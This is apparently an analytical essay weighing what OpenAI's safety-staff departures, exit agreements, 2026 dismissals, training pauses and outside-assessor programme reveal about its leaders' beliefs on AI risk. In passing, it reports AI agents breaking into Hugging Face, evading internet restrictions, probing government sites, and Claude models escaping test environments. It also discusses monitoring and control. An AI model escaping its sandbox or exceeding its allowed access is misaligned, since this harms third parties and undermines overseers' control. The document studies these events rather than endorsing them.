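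OpenAI's failure to replace the people who left is better evidence about its leaders than the departures are, because leaders decide on hiring. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 by October 2024. If Kokotajlo's numbers are right, the share working on AGI safety fell from about 4% to about 1%. In 2025, the company hired 5.7 people for every one who left its research and advanced engineering jobs, according to data from the firm Zeki reported in Fortune (2026). At that ratio, OpenAI would have hired about 80 people as 14 left. It may have found it hard to recruit for this work after Leike's posts, since few people are qualified and most of them would have read the posts. If its leaders instead chose not to rebuild the group, that choice would be consistent with a change in their priorities, their beliefs about risk or their views on method.

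Comparing safety staff with other leavers is more informative. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese report, counted at least 11 senior departures from OpenAI between April and mid-July 2026. They included Heidecke and Achiam, but also the heads of the Sora video project and of OpenAI for Science, and three people who ran the Stargate data-centre project and went to Meta. The report linked the exits to a change of strategy in which OpenAI cut back video generation, hardware and scientific research to concentrate on business customers and revenue. A new belief about extinction would not plausibly explain the loss of the head of video. If a turn towards revenue drove people out of several kinds of exploratory work at once, it could have driven out safety staff too, which favours changed priorities as an explanation.

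### Who joins a safety team and who leaves it

People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely than others to join a team that is trying to prevent it. They are also more likely to quit if they decide the company isn't trying hard enough. People who considered such fears overblown in 2024, such as the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, would have been very unlikely to apply. The alarm in resignation statements therefore partly reflects who took the job.

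This selection can produce a series of alarmed resignations even if the leaders' beliefs don't change. Suppose a chief executive has always put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and recruits researchers who put it at 40%. The researchers join hoping to make the company more cautious. After a year or two, some conclude that they have failed and leave. They may believe the company has changed, when in fact they have learned what its leaders thought all along.

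Selective departures also change the average view of the staff who remain. Imagine that 14 of 30 safety staff put the chance of catastrophe at 40% and the other 16 put it at 10%. If the 14 leave, the average falls from 24% to 10%. An outsider who surveyed the team before and after would see a large drop in concern, although nobody had changed their mind. Executives would also hear far fewer warnings in meetings. Over time this might lower the leaders' own estimates, particularly if Kokotajlo was right that the majority decides which views seem reasonable. In that case, the departures would have helped cause the change in the leaders' beliefs, and an observer would be wrong to read them as a sign that the change had already happened.

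One way to correct for selection is to check whether equally worried people leave other companies as fast. Anthropic recruits heavily among people who fear AI catastrophe, yet its staff stay longer than OpenAI's, according to SignalFire, so worry alone doesn't seem to make people quit. The comparison is rough because the figures cover all staff at both companies, and Anthropic was growing quickly and had other attractions.

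The people who stayed are also evidence. By Kokotajlo's count, 16 people working on AGI safety remained at OpenAI in August 2024, some of whom were his friends. They may have trusted the leaders, thought they could do more good inside, or been waiting for their shares, but reporters seldom ask people why they stay.

### Rival offers and the price of leaving

Many people leave OpenAI simply because someone offers them a better job. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. It expected some of this gap because Anthropic was the fashionable new company, and it also pointed to the freedom Anthropic gave its researchers and the popularity of its products. Fortune (2025) reported that rivals were using very high pay and strict noncompete agreements to keep their best researchers. When Leike and Schulman moved to Anthropic,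 many engineers with no particular complaint about safety were making the same move.

Some moves have since gone the other way. Schulman left Anthropic within months for a startup founded by Murati, and in January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that some of its members were leaving for OpenAI. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety until November 2024, co-founded the same startup. In the summer of 2026 she announced that she was leaving, saying that being a co-founder had harmed her health. Days later The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help to improve their successors, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Someone who had quit in 2024 because she thought OpenAI reckless would be unlikely to return for that job in particular. Her 2024 departure looks more like an ordinary career move, although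 her name appears on lists of departed safety staff.

The usual reply is that some people were willing to give up a lot to leave, which a better offer can't explain. Kokotajlo, the clearest example, was prepared to give up OpenAI equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign an exit agreement that would have limited what he could say. Brundage left for nonprofit work, knowing he would lose access to inside information about the latest systems.

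Such a sacrifice works as a costly signal because it costs less for people who believe AGI is dangerous, just as education costs less for more productive workers in Spence's model. Someone who sees no danger in AGI values $1 million of OpenAI stock at roughly $1 million. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that money will soon be worthless values it at about $500,000, and may also feel that staying would make them partly responsible for what happens. People who hold this second view will therefore sometimes give up the stock, which people who see no danger will almost never do.

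It is much harder to work out how much money someone gave up by moving to another AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unwilling to match the enormous salaries that Meta was offering, according to TechRepublic, so a researcher who chose Anthropic might have turned down a lot of cash, but would have received shares in a very fast-growing company. The founders of a new AI company can end up with equity worth billions. To tell whether Leike or Sutskever gave anything up, we would need to know what OpenAI had offered them to stay, what they received instead, and what they expected the shares to be worth at the time.

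A real sacrifice shows that a departing employee was sincere and makes their account of events more believable, but it doesn't mean they knew more about what the company's leaders believed. At OpenAI, the person who risked the most money was a governance researcher with no access to the leaders' private discussions. Sutskever, who had sat on the board with Altman, left to start his own company and publicly said he was confident in OpenAI.

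## Allowing for those who could not speak freely

Sutskever and Schulman both praised OpenAI as they left, but their praise is weaker evidence if they were not free to write something else. When Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, OpenAI was still asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and it threatened to take back shares from those who refused. It dropped those terms nine days later. Schulman, who left in August, and Brundage, who left in October, therefore wrote under looser rules than Sutskever.

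Suppose the couple by the river hold their lodger's deposit, and the tenancy agreement lets them keep it if the lodger ever criticises the house. If the lodger moves out and says nothing, the lender can't conclude that the house is safe, because a lodger who was frightened of the house but needed the money would also say nothing. If the lodger gives up the deposit to warn the neighbours, the lender should take the warning more seriously than one that cost nothing.

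Restrictions on speech can also make outsiders overestimate the alarm among staff. People who speak despite the penalties tend to be more frightened or angrier than their colleagues, or better able to bear the loss. Anyone who treats them as typical will overestimate how strongly their silent colleagues feel, even while underestimating how many are unhappy.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, the day Leike gave his reasons for resigning. The agreement barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, this was worth millions of dollars.

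Employers in the United States often offer departing staff extra money for promising not to criticise the company. OpenAI instead threatened to take away pay that people had already earned. The agreement was also secret, so outsiders who noticed in early 2024 how few former employees criticised OpenAI could not tell how many had promised not to.

Altman replied on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he hadn't known about it but should have. On 22 May Piper published documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. The founding papers of the entity that handled employees' equity gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel it, and Altman had signed them in April 2023. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, since executives sign papers they haven't read,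 but it means he had a chance to find out three months before the compute pledge. Piper also found that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign, and had warned that those who didn't might be shut out of the sales where staff could turn their equity into cash.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, then said publicly that he had signed only to avoid losing his equity. The exception may matter because senior people are the most likely both to have negotiated a mutual promise and to know what the leaders believed.

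Kokotajlo had refused to sign in April, before any of this was public. The New York Times reported that he valued his stake at roughly $1.7 million. If OpenAI kept its promise not to cancel anyone's equity, he risked that money but did not lose it. His refusal is just as strong a signal either way, because its strength depends on the loss he expected when he refused.

Kahn published his account of the superalignment team's compute shortage on 21 May, two days before the release. Any of his sources who had left OpenAI still had a financial reason to stay anonymous, so their anonymity is not a good reason to doubt them.

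### Estimating how many people stayed silent

Saunders wouldn't say in February 2024 why he had resigned. In July, after the release, he told an interviewer that he had left because he didn't want to work for the Titanic of AI. It would have been wrong to take his earlier silence as a sign that he had left contented.

An outsider can estimate how many people left a company unhappy by dividing the number of public complaints by the chance that an unhappy person would complain publicly. Suppose ten people leave unhappy and each has a 30% chance of complaining publicly. The expected number of complaints is 10 × 0.3 = 3. An outsider who counts only the people who complained would miss the other seven. Dividing the three complaints by 0.3 gives the correct total of ten.

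Of the twenty named safety staff who left in 2024, three voiced disagreement or distrust and three made friendly statements. The table shows how many of the twenty were probably unhappy, depending on how likely an unhappy person was to say so.

| Chance that an unhappy leaver speaks | Unhappy leavers implied by three complaints |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5 |
| 30% | 10 |
| 18% | 17 |

At most seventeen people could have been unhappy if the three friendly statements were sincere. Nobody knows the true chance that an unhappy person would speak, and it surely differed from person to person. Even if it were exactly 30%, the estimate of how many were unhappy would be imprecise. The probability of hearing exactly three complaints is 27% if ten people were unhappy, 13% if five were, and 12% if seventeen were. Three complaints are therefore only about twice as likely with ten unhappy people as with five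 or seventeen.

The chance of speaking also changes over time. If the exit agreements held it down to 10% and the release raised it to 30%, the same ten people would produce one complaint before May 2024 and three afterwards. The number of complaints would triple even though none of the ten had become unhappier. Much of the criticism that former staff published in the summer of 2024 may have predated the release.

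What silence shows depends on the same numbers. Suppose 80% of contented leavers stay silent and the rest say something kind in public. Of the unhappy leavers, 70% stay silent if they are free to speak and 90% if the agreement is in force. A contented leaver is then slightly more likely to stay silent than an unhappy one who is free to speak, but slightly less likely than an unhappy one bound by the agreement, because the agreement forbids criticism but allows praise. Sutskever's friendly words before the release therefore still have some value as evidence, since the published terms did not oblige him to add them.

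### The 2024 letter on a right to warn

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI removed the threat to its former employees' equity, thirteen people published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two came from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton signed by name. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI and could lose their jobs.

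The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments. Companies would not enforce agreements that stopped people from criticising them over risk. They would set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would let staff criticise them openly as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, did not help them much because much of what worried them was legal.

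Platformer complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. They may not have had any. But OpenAI had released its former staff only from the ban on criticism, not from their duty to keep its secrets, so they could call the company reckless but not necessarily describe the meeting that convinced them. Confidentiality is one reason there are so many vague complaints, which are weak evidence of what the leaders did.

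### Legal protection since 2025

California has since met part of the letter's request. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks at companies that train the most powerful models. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

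An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same step anyway. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, and must send each person who reports a monthly update on what the company is doing about it.

But the act allows reports only to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to journalists, the public or independent researchers. An OpenAI employee who believed that the compute pledge had been broken would also struggle to use the act, because a shortfall in compute is hard to describe as a specific and substantial danger.

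The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects former workers as well as current ones, but only if their report concerns a breach of the law. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 that would protect people who report dangers to public safety to regulators or Congress, and would stop companies from using contracts to waive that protection.

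### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The Decoder described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, so his dismissal may have been connected to the board crisis. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, though thezvi's *OpenAI #8* notes that this is his version of events.

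The next case became public on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

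OpenAI immediately said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 9 October it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, which it called a "significant breach of trust". A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the researchers' contributions to safety and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

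On 22 October, the Wall Street Journal again reported more of the company's case. OpenAI had begun the inquiry after a September article about its new model, Astra, led it to suspect a leak. Astra reportedly uses a design that improves performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, and some of the three had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute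 Over Outside Audits* (2026).

The researchers answered OpenAI's first statement on 8 October in a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking the Astra story to The Information, which had published it, and said they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was "without precedent" and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the work. Each researcher also gave a separate account.

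| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, as the researcher describes it | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI told him in person but not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he believed he was following OpenAI's policies |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and executives supported his work, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
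| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive email by mistake "within minutes" |

Chan reported that Balesni also wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three said that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was making their former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that the company would use the case to end METR's work or narrow its access. METR was among the outside assessors OpenAI announced in November, so the company has not ended METR's work.

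### What would decide between the accounts

Neither side denies that Korbak and Balesni talked to outsiders about their work, or that Wang opened the email. They disagree about what OpenAI allowed and why it acted. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can find a real breach of its rules and still punish the people involved more harshly because they have been a nuisance.

OpenAI hasn't identified the information or the policies in question. It didn't directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken and how it protects staff who raise concerns. Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review of either account.

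The dated text of OpenAI's policies would help most with Korbak's case, because it would show whether the relevant rule existed when he sent the messages. OpenAI's agreement with METR would show what he was allowed to share. Balesni's managers could confirm or deny that they knew what he was doing, and the request Wang says she made to the IT department should still be on file.

The chats with Greenblatt are harder to reconstruct. If the messages have disappeared, both sides have only people's memories as evidence of whether the researchers gave away designs. Greenblatt has worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tested OpenAI's internal monitoring with METR in a separate three-week pilot in July and August. Some of his discussions with OpenAI staff may therefore have been authorised, though probably not any about the design of a new model.

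Outsiders would learn most about OpenAI's motive from how it treated other employees. CNBC reported that all three researchers had posted on X in September, either calling for AI companies to pace their progress or raising safety concerns. This looks suspicious only if colleagues who had not spoken up kept their jobs after using Signal or sharing similar material. OpenAI had a reason to be strict with everyone, because police had arrested one of its engineers weeks earlier on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. If its security team had checked product engineers' phones in the same way, the company's account would be much more believable.

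A lawsuit could reveal these records, but SB 53 is poorly suited to this case because it does not protect disclosures to METR or Greenblatt. Balesni's conversations with executives come closer to qualifying, provided he was telling them about a serious danger and not just discussing his project.

### What a muzzle shows about the leaders

OpenAI was ready to threaten pay that people had already earned, which shows that someone there expected criticism to harm the company. Criticism puts off recruits and customers and attracts regulators, so a chief executive would want to avoid it whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 40%. The threat is therefore about equally likely under either estimate, which means the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

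The likelihood ratio for OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism may be slightly below 1 for the more frightened leader. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous, and knows that their own company could make mistakes, should want bad news about safety to reach people who can act on it, and the ban gets in the way. But a frightened leader who also thought OpenAI had to stay ahead of less careful rivals might see damage to its reputation as a danger to the world, and could sincerely defend the ban.

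Rules against revealing secrets are different from rules against criticism. A leader who feared that a hostile government would steal the design of a powerful model would have good reason to protect it, even from friendly researchers. If OpenAI's account of October 2026 is right, the dismissals are compatible with a belief that the risk is high. The exit agreements of 2024 can't be defended in the same way, because a former employee can say that the company is careless without revealing any design.

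We can learn more from the exit agreements about the compute pledge than about leaders' beliefs on risk. Breaking the pledge would hurt OpenAI only if an insider talked, and the agreements made that less likely. A leader who knew the terms when OpenAI promised the 20% in July 2023 would have known that anyone who left and complained about a shortfall might lose their equity. If a leader did know, it is more plausible that OpenAI never meant the promise as a budget. Altman said he hadn't known the terms. If that is true, this reasoning doesn't apply to him, though it may apply to whoever wrote them.

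## Comparing with later conduct and with other companies

OpenAI's treatment of its superalignment team is a single case, and several explanations fit it. Comparing OpenAI with other companies that faced the same competition can help separate them. If competition drove the cuts, safety's share of staff and compute should have fallen across the industry, whereas a change in one leader's belief about risk should have lowered it at one company. Similarly, if the lender in the flood story found that every homeowner on the street had dropped flood insurance in the same year, the premium probably went up. It also helps to compare OpenAI in 2024 with OpenAI in 2026, after its own models had given its leaders a new reason to worry.

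Suppose that safety researchers fell from 4% to 1% of OpenAI's staff, as Kokotajlo's count roughly implies, and that a rival's share fell from 4% to 2%. Competition could explain a halving at both companies, but the further halving at OpenAI would need another explanation. This comparison, which economists call difference in differences, assumes that competition affects every company equally. That is doubtful here, because ChatGPT's success may have raised the value of OpenAI's other uses of compute faster than a rival's. Moves between companies also distort the result. Leike's move to Anthropic lowered OpenAI's count by one and raised Anthropic's by one without changing the industry's total.

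Even good figures would not rule out some explanations. Safety's share of spending could fall at every company because their leaders had all read the same reassuring research, while a fall at just one company could be the result of bad management.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon let some of this work resume under tighter controls and reviewed the rest job by job. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the highest level in the company's safety rules.

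OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to gather evidence that the models were aligned. Many jobs involving Astra also remained paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

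OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. On 20 September, an agent in a test environment got around the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. OpenAI considered this less serious than the earlier incidents. But on 25 September it announced that it had stopped training its latest models, evaluating them and running them with tools, and that it would not restart the training run involved. The halt applied only to internal work, so ChatGPT's users noticed nothing.

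OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, 华尔街见闻 reported in *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. The halt lasted eleven days if it began with the incident, or six if it began with the announcement.

### Two different figures of 20%

OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the work it covered. The company will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin. OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge was also 20%, but of a different total.

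The pledge was for a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The monitoring figure measures extra compute as a share of only the inference (running a model) that OpenAI monitors. If that inference were 10% of the company's compute, monitoring would take another 2%, the top of the range the superalignment team reportedly got. Even if OpenAI monitored everything it ran, monitoring would use 20 units of compute for every 100 units of inference, or a sixth of the total, which is still less than a fifth.

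In absolute terms, though, monitoring may already use more compute than the pledge promised. If OpenAI's compute triples every year, as in the earlier illustration, the promised fifth is only 0.7% of the total by the pledge's fourth year. Monitoring would use that much once the monitored inference reached 3.7% of OpenAI's compute. If monitoring does already use that much, the leaders found the promised amount of compute within weeks once they considered the need urgent, although by then it was a much smaller share of what they had.

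OpenAI also pledged the compute for a different purpose, research on controlling future systems smarter than people. Monitoring limits the damage from models the company already runs, and a leader who thought extinction impossible would still pay to stop those models from breaking into other companies' servers. Monitoring costs also rise and fall with the amount of risky work, so OpenAI would spend more on monitoring if it trained more aggressively. The spending is good evidence that the leaders fear another break-in, but it is weak evidence about whether they fear a catastrophe.

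### How much the pauses cost

The pauses count as a costly signal only if they were expensive. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no figures.

The lengths of the pauses allow a rough comparison. Giving up a fifth of a year's training would mean stopping for 73 days. The two-week pause and the September halt add up to between 20 and 25 days, and they covered only some of the company's training. OpenAI also kept some of the chips running smaller experiments in the meantime. The effect on its products is harder to judge. Astra's planned release date was unclear, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so the pause may have delayed the release by weeks or barely at all.

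The hold on the largest run was potentially the most expensive measure. In November OpenAI agreed to let METR examine its "largest reinforcement learning run to date", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This may have been a different run, but if it was the one on hold in August, OpenAI had started it within about three months of announcing the hold.

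Abandoning the September run set OpenAI back more than a delay would have, because it lost the work it had already put in. That loss would have been expensive if the run was in its final week, but very small if it had just begun.

### Other reasons to pause

OpenAI had several reasons to stop besides a belief in catastrophe. Its agents had attacked another company, which reported them to law enforcement. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that state attorneys general had already secured commitments from the company on this kind of safety decision. If OpenAI had carried on and its agents had attacked someone else, a court could have treated the first attack as a warning that OpenAI ignored.

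If legal risk was the main motive, we would expect OpenAI to have stopped whatever could cause another intrusion and resumed once its models were contained. The September halt fits this well, since it ended when OpenAI had cut training off from the internet. Legal risk explains the hold on the largest run less well, because OpenAI said it was waiting for more evidence of alignment. That evidence matters most to someone worried about what the model would try to do if it got out.

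The effect of public pressure is harder to separate from that of leaders' beliefs. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a statement in favour of slowing down, according to SmarterX. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also described pressure from lawmakers and technical experts. However, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI was not simply obeying the government.

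The exact start of the September halt would help show whether bad publicity caused it. Condon reported that OpenAI decided on the halt hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, which makes publicity a plausible cause. But if OpenAI stopped on 20 September, when the agent reached the chatbot, it acted five days before the disclosure.

A company might also call a delay a safety measure when its new model had disappointed. That is a poor explanation for the August pause, because OpenAI was reacting to unusually strong results and released Astra within a month. It could explain the abandoned September run, since outsiders don't know how that run performed. In Astra's case, it is more natural to suspect that OpenAI was promoting the model, because announcing that a model is almost too dangerous to train also suggests to customers that it is very good.

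OpenAI's own rules gave it another reason to pause. According to Fortune, its Preparedness Framework already committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level, so its leaders could have been following their own policy without being any more worried than before. But the framework didn't settle whether Astra had reached that level, and the evidence was preliminary. Leaders who wanted to avoid the rule could have waited for firmer results. OpenAI paused because Astra might have reached the Critical level, and that choice seems better evidence of real concern than the length of the pause.

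It was also a better kind of commitment than the compute pledge, because it named an event and an action. OpenAI's staff could see whether the action followed without having to interpret a figure like the pledge's 20%.

The pauses do not show what the leaders believed in 2024. The break-in was new evidence, and someone relaxed about AI in 2024 could reasonably have become frightened in July 2026. Also, only two of the six leaders from 2023, Altman and Brockman, remained at OpenAI.

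### Pachocki's call for shared slowdowns

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in his 6 September essay *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (Pachocki, 2026). He expected AI systems to increasingly drive their own development within a few years and was concerned that nobody was ready for the consequences. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

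This is more direct than anything an observer could infer from a budget, though Pachocki gave no probability of catastrophe. He also explained why someone this worried would keep developing AI. He thought the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other people's AI, including agents built to do harm. He also thought OpenAI had to automate its own research to stay at the frontier, but he stressed that he didn't think the research community as a whole should speed up. In the model of the safety share, such a leader thinks the risk is high and also puts a high value on other uses of compute, partly because of that risk.

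The essay also gives some support to the idea that OpenAI's leaders changed their view of how to make AI safe. Pachocki wrote that progress on alignment had usually been tied to progress on AI in general, as with training on people's ratings and monitoring the reasoning that models write out. He dated OpenAI's first convincing results with reasoning models to mid-2023, around the time of the compute pledge, and said the company had understood their possible value for monitoring as it developed them. So while Sutskever and Leike were setting up a separate safety team, other researchers at OpenAI were finding a safety method through mainstream research. Executives who preferred that approach might have denied the team resources without being any less worried about risk.

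Pachocki was writing three years later about a method his own side of the company had developed, and he may have made the history tidier than it was. He also admitted that OpenAI could rely on this monitoring less and less. If the leaders did bet on it in 2023, the bet looked worse by the time he described it.

OpenAI's other conduct that week suggested it was moving fast. It had released Astra three days before the essay. On the same day as the essay, it published figures showing that its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). The median researcher's daily use of models would have cost an outside developer more than $600.

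A simple model shows how a leader could sincerely want a shared slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose the leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if two rival companies both race, 6% if one of them slows down and 2% if both do. The leader's company loses 6 units of business if it slows down alone, because its customers go to the rival, and 2 units if both companies slow down. Let v be the value the leader puts on removing one percentage point of risk.

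Slowing down alone removes 4 points, so it is worthwhile if 4v > 6, or v > 1.5. A shared slowdown removes 8 points, so it is worthwhile if 8v > 2, or v > 0.25. A leader whose v is between 0.25 and 1.5 will ask for a shared slowdown and keep racing until there is one. This behavior is consistent with a sixfold range of v, and it doesn't show whether the leader's beliefs or values explain it.

A leader who doesn't care could make the same appeal, expecting nobody to agree to it. The test is whether the company slows down once a rival accepts, or does so without an agreement. Altman wrote in August that the field would have to coordinate on shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI's pauses that summer were unilateral but short, and a leader will pause alone for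 a short time at a much lower v than for a long time.

### The outside assessors

On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators access to OpenAI's systems similar to that of its employees. Anthropic had already said it would set up such a programme. On 16 November OpenAI announced narrower terms. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said these terms fell far short of the promise.

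Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's assessors would have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacted them but wasn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

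The four arrangements differ a good deal.

| Organisation | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own tests missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
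| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

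That right is the biggest improvement on 2023. Altman's September promise resembles the compute pledge in that OpenAI delivered less than the wording suggested. This time, outsiders could compare the promise with what was delivered within days, because OpenAI and the assessors had published the terms. With the pledge, they had to wait ten months for a reporter to find people who would talk.

The programme is ambiguous evidence of the leaders' beliefs. Letting METR look for missed failures in the largest run is risky for a company that expects it to find some, and a leader who only wanted good publicity could have offered something safer. But according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the programme as meeting commitments it had made under an accord with the White House, and didn't mention Altman's broader pledge. Anthropic's earlier announcement would also have made it awkward for OpenAI to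 do nothing. Mowshowitz still welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen its assessors well.

The assessors will examine models, safeguards and tests. They could find that an alignment method doesn't work, but the published scopes don't include checking how OpenAI divides its compute or staff. The 2023 pledge therefore remains as hard to verify as before.

### Anthropic under the same pressure

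Anthropic is the most useful comparison, because former OpenAI staff founded it with safety as a central aim, and its leaders warn about catastrophe at least as strongly as OpenAI's do. If even Anthropic compromised on safety, competition would be a more likely cause than complacency.

In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its safety rules to stop training powerful models if their abilities outran its capacity to control them. In an explanation quoted by Axios, it argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the world could end up less safe because the least careful companies would set the pace. The leader in the two-company model reasons the same way when its v is too low for it to slow down alone. This reasoning is compatible with great fear, and Anthropic gave no sign in its argument of thinking the danger had shrunk.

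The same argument also suits a company that would rather not stop. One test is whether Anthropic supports rules that would make every company pause together, since a company that objects only to pausing alone should want them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called publicly in September for slower development of the most advanced systems, and Altman supported the call, according to 北京商报. A company can publicly support a shared slowdown without slowing down itself, so Anthropic's lobbying on specific laws would be stronger evidence.

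When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, although it had already disclosed incidents of its own. In July and August it reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude models had got out of their test environments. According to 北京商报, Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to teams working on security and reliability, freezing some of its reinforcement learning environments and pausing non-essential training.

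Anthropic stopped some work unilaterally, months after it had given up its commitment to do so. The two companies had different rules when the incidents happened but responded similarly. This suggests that the incidents, and the legal and public pressure that came with them, shaped the companies' conduct that summer more than the wording of their policies did. The similarity also weakens any argument that OpenAI's pauses reveal something special about Altman.

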